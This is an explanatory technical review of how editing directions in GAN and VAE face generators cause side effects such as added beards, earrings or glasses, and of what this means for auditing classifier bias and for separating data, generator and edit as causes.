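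This discarded a third of the faces, so many grids must have lost at least one. If the losses had been independent, only about 4% of the grids would have kept all eight faces. The losses probably clustered in certain grids, so more than 4% should be complete, but the final comparison was still less closely matched than the original design.

### Hair length mattered and skin tone did not

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. Both made more mistakes on women than on men, especially on women with shorter hair. Hair length made almost no difference for men, and changing skin tone had no consistent effect.

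To separate the attributes further, they fitted a logistic regression for each classifier:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong. Each of the 17 variables $x_j$ is 1 if the raters placed the face in the corresponding category, such as "beard" or "dark skin", and 0 otherwise. A coefficient of 0.69 means that being in the category doubles the odds of an error when the other categories stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible.

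The same two classifiers had done worst on darker-skinned women in a replica of the parliamentarians' portraits. Balakrishnan and colleagues think hair length explains the conflict, because darker-skinned women in the portraits more often have short hair. They conclude that developers need more training images of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, whereas results on the portraits would lead developers to add more images of darker-skinned women.

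The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Besides the gap at equal hair length, Muthukumar and colleagues found one when they trained classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. Depending on the classifier, accuracy was 66% to 82% for darker-skinned women and 81% to 98% for lighter-skinned women. They suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks explain this gap. The two groups also seem to define short hair differently. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that almost no lighter-skinned women in the portraits have short hair, while Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46%.

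Both results could be correct because the tests measure different things. An edit that darkens the skin but leaves the bone structure, lips and makeup unchanged tests whether skin tone itself causes errors. The groups of people in the portraits differ in many ways at once. Skin tone itself could have no effect on a classifier that still fails more often on women of African descent because its training photographs contain few faces like theirs. Training it on more photographs of darker-skinned women might then reduce those errors.

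### Beards on men with longer hair

Balakrishnan and colleagues report that lengthening a man's hair sometimes also gave him a beard. They found that longer hair made almost no difference to a gender classifier's error rate on men, though one would expect it to cause more mistakes. They think the beards were probably one reason, since a beard makes a man easier to classify. The beards could come from the training photographs or from the editing method.

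An example with invented error rates shows how a beard can hide the effect of hair:

| | Short hair | Longer hair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate without a beard | 6% | 12% |
| Error rate with a beard | 1.5% | 3% |
| Share of men with a beard | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate for all men | 5.1% | 4.8% |

Longer hair doubles the error rate both for men with beards and for men without them, but when all men are pooled, the error rates for longer and shorter hair are nearly equal. If raters have recorded which men have beards, a regression can compare hair lengths within each group and recover most of the effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues use this reasoning to answer the objection that their edits are imperfect, arguing that with human ratings "one does not need to rely on the synthesis method being perfect".

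For beards, this is a reasonable answer, but it has limits. To separate the effects of hair length and beards, the regression needs enough long-haired men without beards and short-haired men with them. It also had only two categories for facial hair, one of which combined light beards with none. If the edit adds light stubble, the man may stay in the same category, in which case the regression will not correct for the change.

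Ratings may be less useful for preventing side effects than for correcting for them afterwards. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that projection can remove an unwanted attribute from the edits once people have rated it. But beards still appeared when they edited hair length, even though facial hair was one of the seven rated attributes and the projection procedure, as they describe it, should have made the hair-length direction perpendicular to the facial-hair direction.

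### Earrings that nobody rated

Editing a dark-skinned man's face into a woman's tended to add earrings. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the ratings, which did not cover earrings, so the regression could not correct for earrings. They were a hidden confounder, an unrecorded difference between the groups that could affect the result.

This confounder could contribute to the main finding. A classifier may use earrings as a sign that a face is female. If dark-skinned women in the grids wear earrings more often than light-skinned women, the earrings will lower the error rate for dark-skinned women and could hide a harmful effect of dark skin on accuracy.

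Suppose earrings halve the error rate for a woman, and that 50% of the dark-skinned women and 10% of the light-skinned women in the grids wear them. Earrings would then cut the error rate by 25% for dark-skinned women and by 5% for light-skinned women. If dark skin itself raised the error rate by about 27%, the two groups would still appear to have equal error rates.

Earrings are unlikely to hide a much larger effect of skin tone. On the parliamentarians' portraits, a simple CelebA-trained classifier built by Muthukumar and colleagues misclassified 29.5% of darker-skinned women and 13.2% of lighter-skinned women. Even if every darker-skinned woman wore earrings and no lighter-skinned woman did, earrings that halved the error rate would not quite hide a gap this large. The recolouring experiment also supports a small effect of skin tone, and earrings cannot explain its result because changing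 a photograph's brightness does not add them.

But nobody knows how many other unrated features changed. The raters did not assess glasses, clothing, eyebrows or the shape of the face. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the earrings by looking at the images, and a subtler change, such as a slightly narrower jaw, would be easier to miss.

### What the regression assumes

Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions under which a coefficient measures the effect of an attribute on the classifier's errors.

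The regression assumes that the attributes have separate effects that add on the log-odds scale, so a single coefficient for hair length applies to both men and women. This is doubtful for a gender classifier, because longer hair should make women easier to classify and men harder. If the two effects were equally strong, they could cancel and give a coefficient near zero even though the classifier relied heavily on hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be poor, and they found that age and gender also interact. For example, the CelebA-trained classifier often mistook young boys for girls. Fitting separate regressions for men and women would address the problem with hair.

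The regression must also include every relevant attribute, which the earrings show is hard to guarantee.

Finally, the regression must leave out attributes that the one under study influences. Suppose the gender edit adds makeup, and the makeup causes some of the change in errors. Holding makeup fixed removes this part from the effect of gender. This is correct only if makeup counts as a side effect rather than as part of the edit. Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same point about earrings, whose relevance to gender depends on the culture. Rating more attributes therefore doesn't settle which ones the regression should include.

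The ratings also define what counts as an error, which can hide biases that people and classifiers share. If an edit shortens a woman's hair and both the raters and the classifier then label the face male, the classifier's answer counts as correct. If the raters are unsure, the face is dropped from the test. Either outcome could make the classifier appear less dependent on hair than it is. A generated face doesn't belong to a real person, so there is no other record of gender to check against.

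### From gender to identity

Two of the researchers later applied the method to face recognition. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) generated 600 artificial people, 100 for each combination of two genders and three racial groups, and varied each one's pose, lighting, expression and age. They used latent directions only for attributes they couldn't control more directly. Their generator has a separate setting for pose, and another network changed the lighting.

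The race and gender directions were fitted to a classifier's labels for 100,000 faces, despite the earlier concern that a classifier's biases would enter the edits. One annotator then checked the results and selected, from 1,000 starting faces, 300 whose six versions looked realistic and matched the intended groups. An algorithm chose 100 varied faces from those 300.

For each of 48,000 pairs of images, nine people judged whether both showed the same person. Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. They used this average, rather than the intended result of the edit, to decide whether the pair counted as a match. Three publicly available recognition networks all made the fewest errors on white faces. This doesn't contradict the negligible effect of skin tone on gender classifiers, because the race directions can change facial features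 as well as skin tone, and recognising a person is a different task from classifying gender.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can still change other attributes, especially when several edits are combined. Their raters assessed skin tone, gender, expression, age and realism, but not glasses. Human judgements of identity, like face-recognition scores, may not reveal added glasses either. If an age edit adds glasses, the pair will probably still count as a match. If the glasses then cause a recognition network to make errors, those errors will appear to come from the change in age.

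## Whether the side effect comes from the data, the generator or the edit

When an age edit adds glasses, the cause could be the training photographs, the generator's design, the faces used to fit the direction, or the classifier. To find out which, an experimenter would have to change one of these and keep the other three the same.

### What each explanation predicts

| Change only | Prediction if this is the cause |
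| --- | --- |
| The training photographs | After training on photographs in which age and glasses are unrelated, the same design ages faces without adding glasses |
| The generator's design | Two designs trained on the same photographs add glasses to different extents |
| The faces used to fit the direction | A new direction in the same generator ages faces but adds fewer glasses |
| The classifier that scores the edits | The measured side effect changes, although the images are the same |

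In InterFaceGAN, the classifier that measures side effects also selects the faces used to fit the edit direction, so its errors can cause a visible side effect as well as a false measurement. Testing whether the classifier caused a visible side effect requires refitting the direction with a new classifier, while testing for a false measurement only requires using the new classifier to rescore the same images.

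Most published comparisons change the editing direction, because this doesn't require retraining the generator. But finding a direction with fewer side effects does not rule out the training photographs as a cause.

### Two ways to remove the same side effect

The linear model shows how both explanations can be true. Suppose a generator has two independent Gaussian coordinates, and its age and glasses scores have a correlation of $\rho$. One way to produce this correlation is

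$$s_{\text{age}} = z_1, \qquad s_{\text{glasses}} = \rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, z_2$$

In PGGAN's faces, the correlation between age and glasses is 0.35, so the glasses score is $0.35 z_1 + 0.94 z_2$. Raising $z_1$ by 1 raises the age score by 1 and the glasses score by 0.35.

The two vectors that predict the scores here are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.35, 0.94)$, and their cosine equals the correlation of 0.35. A different generator could use other coordinates, but if its scores were linear in Z, the cosine would still equal that correlation.

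An editor does not have to move along either of them. Raising $z_1$ by 1 and lowering $z_2$ by 0.37 gives

$$\Delta s_{\text{age}} = 1, \qquad \Delta s_{\text{glasses}} = 0.35 - 0.94 \times 0.37 \approx 0$$

An edit like this exists for any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. At a correlation of exactly 1, $z_2$ drops out of the second formula, so the two scores are identical and no edit can change one without the other. With more attributes, an edit can change the target's score alone as long as that score is not an exact weighted sum of the other scores.

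The photographs therefore determine the angle between the vectors that predict the attributes, and the editor chooses which vector to move along. Either removing the correlation from the photographs or choosing the other direction would eliminate the side effect, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 60% of it to the data and 40% to the edit.

In this model, the generator's design affects the side effect only by changing how faithfully the generator reproduces the correlation. In a real generator, the design can also matter because attribute scores vary nonlinearly with the latent code, or because the latent space, like W, has a distribution that is not fixed in advance.

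### CelebA-HQ against FFHQ

Comparing StyleGAN with PGGAN helps test the data explanation, because smiling and gender are correlated in StyleGAN's training photographs (FFHQ) but not in PGGAN's (CelebA-HQ). When Shen and colleagues edited faces to look more male, the smiling score fell by 0.24 in StyleGAN's Z space and by 0.07 in PGGAN. The side effect was larger in the generator whose training photographs contain the correlation, as we would expect if it came from the data.

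But the generator's design changed along with the photographs. Another difference was that Shen and colleagues moved each $w$ code part of the way toward the average in the first eight layers in all their StyleGAN experiments. As in StyleFlow, this probably made unusual combinations of attributes rarer.

The results in W are another reason not to attribute the side effect to the training photographs alone. The gender edit lowered the smiling score by only 0.07 in W, the same as in PGGAN. This differs from the result in Z, although both spaces belong to the same generator, trained on the same photographs. The difference between Z and W may depend on how the direction was fitted, because Doubinsky and colleagues refitted it in W and measured a drop of 0.22.

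A StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ would help to separate the explanations. Comparing it with PGGAN would show the effect of the generator's design, and comparing it with the usual StyleGAN would show the effect of the training photographs. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) used such a model and the usual StyleGAN, both from the code that Shen and colleagues released.

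Li and Xu wanted to find attributes that sway a classifier, so they did not measure side effects directly. They moved codes in W along the existing directions for age, smiling, glasses and head direction, in five steps of 1.2 units, and recorded how much a gender classifier's output changed per step. For each combination of classifier and generator, they reported the attribute with the largest average change:

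| Gender classifier trained on | StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ | StyleGAN trained on FFHQ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| FFHQ | 0.10 | 0.06 |

If FFHQ's correlations produced larger side effects on gender, the right-hand column should have the larger numbers, but it does not. This is only weak evidence against the data explanation, because the largest change may come from a different attribute in each generator. It is also unclear whether the face looked more male or the classifier was responding to something else, such as the angle of the head.

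The small size of the measured changes is also a problem. If a face went steadily from certainly female to certainly male, the classifier's output would change by 0.20 per step, but moving along the gender direction itself changed it by only 0.04 to 0.11. With so weak a response to the intended edit, the measurement is unlikely to detect a modest difference in side effects. Re-scoring age and glasses edits in the same two StyleGANs would be a better test, and it would not require training a new generator.

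### Training data with a known correlation

Face collections differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so Träuble, Creager and colleagues used simpler images in which they could set the correlation themselves (*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, 2020). They trained 4,260 variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Like the codes in Z, a VAE's codes are meant to follow a fixed Gaussian distribution.

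In each of three collections of images, Träuble and colleagues linked one pair of properties and left the rest independent. In Shapes3D, which shows simple objects in a room, they linked the size of the object to the viewing angle. If $u$ and $v$ are the two properties, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of choosing a training image was proportional to

$$e^{-(u-v)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

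Images in which the two properties had similar values came up most often, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger link between the properties. The experiments used $\sigma$ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and also included models trained without any link. If the properties are treated as continuous, these three settings correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16. The correlation of 0.40 is close to the 0.42 between age and gender in PGGAN's faces.

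For each correlation, they trained 180 models, using six training methods, six settings and five random starts. They then scored how difficult it was to separate two properties in the latent code, with higher scores meaning more entanglement:

| Collection and properties | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D, linked pair | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
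| dSprites, linked pair | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, linked pair | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D, other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The column headings give the approximate correlation in the training images. In all three collections, the linked pair became more entangled as the correlation rose, while the other pairs hardly changed. Only the training images differed between columns, so the correlation must have caused the increase. This is the strongest evidence that the data matter. But the increase ranged from nearly fivefold in Shapes3D to a quarter in MPI3D.

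All six training methods were designed or commonly used to learn separate properties, but they failed to separate those that were strongly linked in the training data. In the Shapes3D model that scored best on a standard measure, one coordinate changed size and viewing angle together, in the way they were linked in training, and another changed them in the opposite way. Moving either coordinate therefore changed both properties.

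Träuble and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a model with independent latent coordinates can match correlated data exactly only if at least one coordinate affects more than one property. If each coordinate controlled exactly one property, the model would produce the properties independently and generate rare combinations too often.

The two-coordinate example above is consistent with this result, since $z_1$ changes both age and glasses. The proof rules out giving every attribute its own coordinate, but an edit that moves both coordinates at once can still change one attribute without changing the other. The proof also assumes a fixed distribution of independent codes, so it does not apply to StyleGAN's W space.

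### Correcting the entanglement without changing the correlation

Träuble and colleagues then tried to undo the entanglement in the trained Shapes3D models. They used a small number of labelled images to fit a linear regression that predicted size and viewing angle from the two coordinates that mixed them. They replaced the two coordinates with these predictions.

With 100 labels, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the middle one, compared with 0.08 for the other pairs. With 10,000 labels, the scores were barely better, at 0.15 and 0.10. The training images and the trained decoder stayed the same, so most of the entanglement could be removed after training, even though the correlated data had caused it. The linear model predicts the same for faces.

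The regression worked less well when the mixing involved more than two coordinates, or when a property had no natural order, such as an object's colour. A non-linear function helped in these cases.

In another experiment, the models trained on pairs of images that differed in only one property. The pairs preserved the overall correlation, so an object could change size only a little while the viewing angle stayed the same. These models separated the properties much better, often perfectly by the standard measure, however strong the correlation was.

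Images with correlated properties do not have to produce entangled coordinates if training also shows which properties can change alone. For faces, photographs of the same person with and without glasses would show this. CelebA has about twenty images per person, but PGGAN's training did not use information about who was in each picture.

Träuble and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to high-resolution images. In addition, the entanglement score measures how a code represents two properties, not how much an edit along a fitted direction changes them.

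### Generators trained on skewed data

Li and Xu ran a controlled experiment with VAEs trained on two versions of SmallNORB, a collection of images of toys. The attributes were independent in the balanced version, while in the skewed version the yes-or-no labels for two chosen attributes matched in 90% of the images, a correlation of 0.8.

They then used three methods to look for the attribute that biased a classifier, and measured how far the direction each method found overlapped with the classifier's target attribute. The table gives the average absolute cosine and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation:

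| Method | Generator trained on balanced data | Generator trained on skewed data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best single VAE coordinate | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 0.19 ± 0.16 |
| Hessian Penalty | 0.26 ± 0.16 | 0.29 ± 0.18 |
| Li and Xu's method | 0.10 ± 0.11 | 0.13 ± 0.11 |

The overlap grew by 0.03 for every method, as expected if the side effect comes from the data. But the results vary so much across the 60 combinations of attributes and VAE types in each average that a difference of 0.03 is only about 1 to 1.5 standard errors, if the results are independent. The agreement between the three methods adds little evidence, because all three were applied to the same generators.

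The test's design may also have hidden a larger effect. Li and Xu required their reference directions to be perpendicular and fitted them to balanced images. Even if the skewed generators had linked two attributes, the cosine between their reference directions would still have been zero.

Another of their figures suggests the opposite. Moving along the reference direction for the biasing attribute changed the classifier's output by 0.06 per step in the balanced generators and 0.02 in the skewed ones. One would expect a larger change in the skewed generators if that movement had also changed the target attribute. However, moving along the target's own direction also had a smaller effect in the skewed generators (0.03 against 0.05), so they may have produced less varied images along both directions.

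Li and Xu first tried fitting a separate direction for each attribute, as InterFaceGAN does, but moving along one direction strongly changed other attributes, even after the projection that Balakrishnan and colleagues used. They suspected that fitting the directions separately was the cause, so they fitted them all together instead. Their main experiments used generators trained on images with independent attributes, so side effects can apparently occur without any correlation in the training images. They give no figures for these side effects, so their size is unclear.

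### Combinations missing from the photographs

A better direction can remove a side effect only if the generator can produce the combination of attributes the edit needs. The evidence suggests that generators can often produce combinations absent from their training data.

Träuble and colleagues trained a Shapes3D model on data in which large objects practically never appeared at certain viewing angles. The model could still reconstruct images of these combinations. Their latent codes extended the pattern of the training codes, and changing the other properties starting from these codes worked normally. But because the model received each image as input, the result shows that the decoder can produce these combinations, but not how often they would appear among randomly generated images.

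In a less extreme example, Shen and colleagues could add glasses to many faces generated by PGGAN and turn heads to the side, even though its training set, CelebA-HQ, contains few faces with glasses and few in profile. However, making a face younger could produce a child in StyleGAN but not in PGGAN, which they attribute to the greater variety of StyleGAN's training set, FFHQ.

The generator's design also matters. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator penalises faces unlike any in the photographs, which discourages the generator from making combinations that never occur in them. *CausalGAN* produces women with moustaches because its generator receives each label as a separate input, so an editor can request "female" and "moustache" together. That combination never came up during training, so the discriminator could not penalise it, and nothing in training tested whether such faces were realistic.

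### Does the generator strengthen correlations?

A generator amplifies a correlation if two attributes are more strongly linked in its output than in its training photographs. This could happen simply because GANs tend to miss some of the variation in their data. Suppose the photographs have the same mix as the earlier example with four points, where 45% of faces are young without glasses, 30% are old without glasses, 5% are young with glasses and 20% are old with glasses. The correlation between age and glasses is then 0.35. If the generator makes only half as many young faces with glasses as it should, the correlation rises to 0.41, and if it makes none, to 0.49.

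If the generator amplifies the correlation between age and glasses, the plain age direction would add glasses more often than the training photographs would explain. It would be worse if the generator could not produce older faces without glasses at all, because there might then be no realistic face for the projected edit to reach.

PGGAN shows little sign of changing the correlations in its training data, since its generated faces had nearly the same correlations as the photographs. So for the five attributes that Shen and colleagues studied, most of the overlap between PGGAN's directions probably reflects correlations already in CelebA-HQ, at least as the classifier scores them. But PGGAN could lose some combinations of three or more attributes even if the pairwise correlations stay similar. For example, young women with glasses could become much rarer without much change in the correlation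 between any two of those attributes.

*CausalGAN* describes a more serious way a generator can link attributes by itself. Early in training, the generator may produce only a few typical faces for a label, or even the same face whenever the glasses label is on. If that face is an old man's, switching on glasses also changes age and gender, even if these are only weakly related to glasses in the photographs. *CausalGAN* counters this with an additional network trained to recover the labels from the generated images. Early in training, the generator is trained to make this network fail, which it can do only by producing varied faces for each label.

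### Changing only the direction or the classifier

The evidence that the choice of direction matters is strong for Z. In PGGAN, balancing the sample used to fit the direction removed about three-quarters of the glasses edit's effect on gender, while the photographs, the generator and the classifier stayed the same.

A new direction in W did not reliably improve the age edit. Projection in Z produces an older face without glasses, so the training photographs have not made this combination impossible for StyleGAN. It is still uncertain whether a straight path in W leads from most young faces to such a face. If it does, the side effect comes from the method used to fit the direction, but if the paths have to curve, the generator is part of the cause.

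Classifier errors cannot account for every side effect. Balakrishnan and colleagues fitted their directions to human ratings and had people rate the edited faces. Lengthening a man's hair still sometimes added a beard. The classifier's role is less certain for age and glasses, because the two classifiers used to detect these side effects in PGGAN were both trained on CelebA's labels.

### Does the pattern survive a change of architecture?

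The linear argument assumes only that a GAN's codes are Gaussian and that attribute scores are roughly linear in the code, so it should apply to other generators with these properties. Träuble and colleagues' results support this, since stronger correlations in the training images also produced more entanglement in VAEs, a different kind of generator.

Diffusion models also start from Gaussian noise, but editors often change the network's internal features instead of the noise. The distribution of those features is not fixed in advance, so near-perpendicular directions may be as unreliable there as in W.

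In a 2026 comparison, He and colleagues found that side effects persist in diffusion editors too, but they did not test whether the cause is the same as in GANs. Testing this would require training a GAN and a diffusion model on the same photographs, fitting directions to the same labels, and comparing edits that change the target attribute by the same amount. Repeating the test with a second set of photographs, in which age and glasses are unrelated, would show how much of the side effect in each model depends on the data.

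### Why the photographs cannot determine the edit

Even a generator that matches its training photographs perfectly could have almost any side effect. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that a model cannot learn to separate the underlying properties of unlabeled data without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

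Suppose one coordinate of a generator controls age and another controls glasses. Rotating every code by 45 degrees in the plane of those two coordinates before it enters the generator makes both coordinates change both age and glasses. The rotation leaves the distribution of Gaussian codes unchanged, so the new generator produces exactly the same faces equally often, and no collection of photographs could be evidence for one generator over the other.

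Labels solve this particular problem, because a direction fitted to them rotates with the codes. They do not solve every version of it. Suppose that a face has glasses when $z_2$ is above 1.64, and that its age depends only on $z_1$. Now build a second generator that reverses the sign of $z_2$ for young faces:

$$g'(z_1, z_2) = \begin{cases} g(z_1, z_2) & \text{if } z_1 \geq 0 \\ g(z_1, -z_2) & \text{if } z_1 < 0 \end{cases}$$

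Positive and negative values of $z_2$ are equally likely, so both generators make the same faces with the same labels in the same proportions. Age and glasses are unrelated in both. But when $z_1$ is raised from −1 to 1 in a code with $z_2 = 2$, the face from the first generator keeps its glasses, while the face from the second gains glasses as it ages. In the second generator, the same edit removes glasses from a face with $z_2 = -2$.

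A real network would not contain such an abrupt switch, but a gradual rotation that depends on age could have a similar effect. If anything rules this out, it is the tendency of trained networks to change smoothly, which is an assumption about the generator rather than a fact about the photographs. Re-scoring would miss the side effect in this example because as many faces lose glasses as gain them, so the average stays the same.

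Choosing a measure of disentanglement adds more assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that measures do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

### Selecting faces and imposing an attribute

There is also the question of what an ideal age edit should do to glasses, and the answer depends on why the two attributes are correlated. In the photographs from the amplification example, 10% of young people and 40% of old people wear glasses. Three explanations fit these figures equally well, but they imply different results for young people who are made old:

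| Why age and glasses are correlated | Share with glasses after ageing |
| --- | --- |
| Ageing makes people more likely to need glasses | 40% |
| Glasses make annotators more likely to label someone old | 10% |
| Something else, such as who gets photographed, affects both | 10% |

When an age edit adds glasses to some faces, the glasses are correct in the first case and a side effect in the other two. Collecting more photographs of the same kind would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

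*CausalGAN* uses a causal graph to specify which attributes should change when another is edited. In CelebA, 48% of people smile, but 76% of those with a slightly open mouth do. The paper assumes that smiling causes the mouth to open, but not the reverse. Among generated faces selected for an open mouth, 76% should therefore smile, while switching the open-mouth label on should leave the share at 48%. The paper illustrates each case with only about ten faces, too few to confirm the percentages.

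According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey of causal image generators, imposing an attribute on an image can change the attributes it causes but not the attributes that cause it. If being male influences having a moustache, for example, changing a man's face into a woman's should remove his moustache. Selecting images that already have an attribute is different, because the selected images can also differ from the rest in the attributes that cause it.

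*CausalGAN* assumes a causal graph, which can't be inferred from the labels alone. The model reproduced the frequencies of CelebA's labels almost perfectly when the graph had an arrow between every pair of labels, and did so again when every arrow was reversed. But in the reversed graph a moustache influences gender, so adding one to a woman's face would be expected to make the face male.

If the causal graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes, matching the label frequencies is enough to predict what happens when an editor imposes an attribute. But hidden common causes are hard to rule out for celebrity photographs, because age and gender may both affect who becomes famous and whose pictures are collected.
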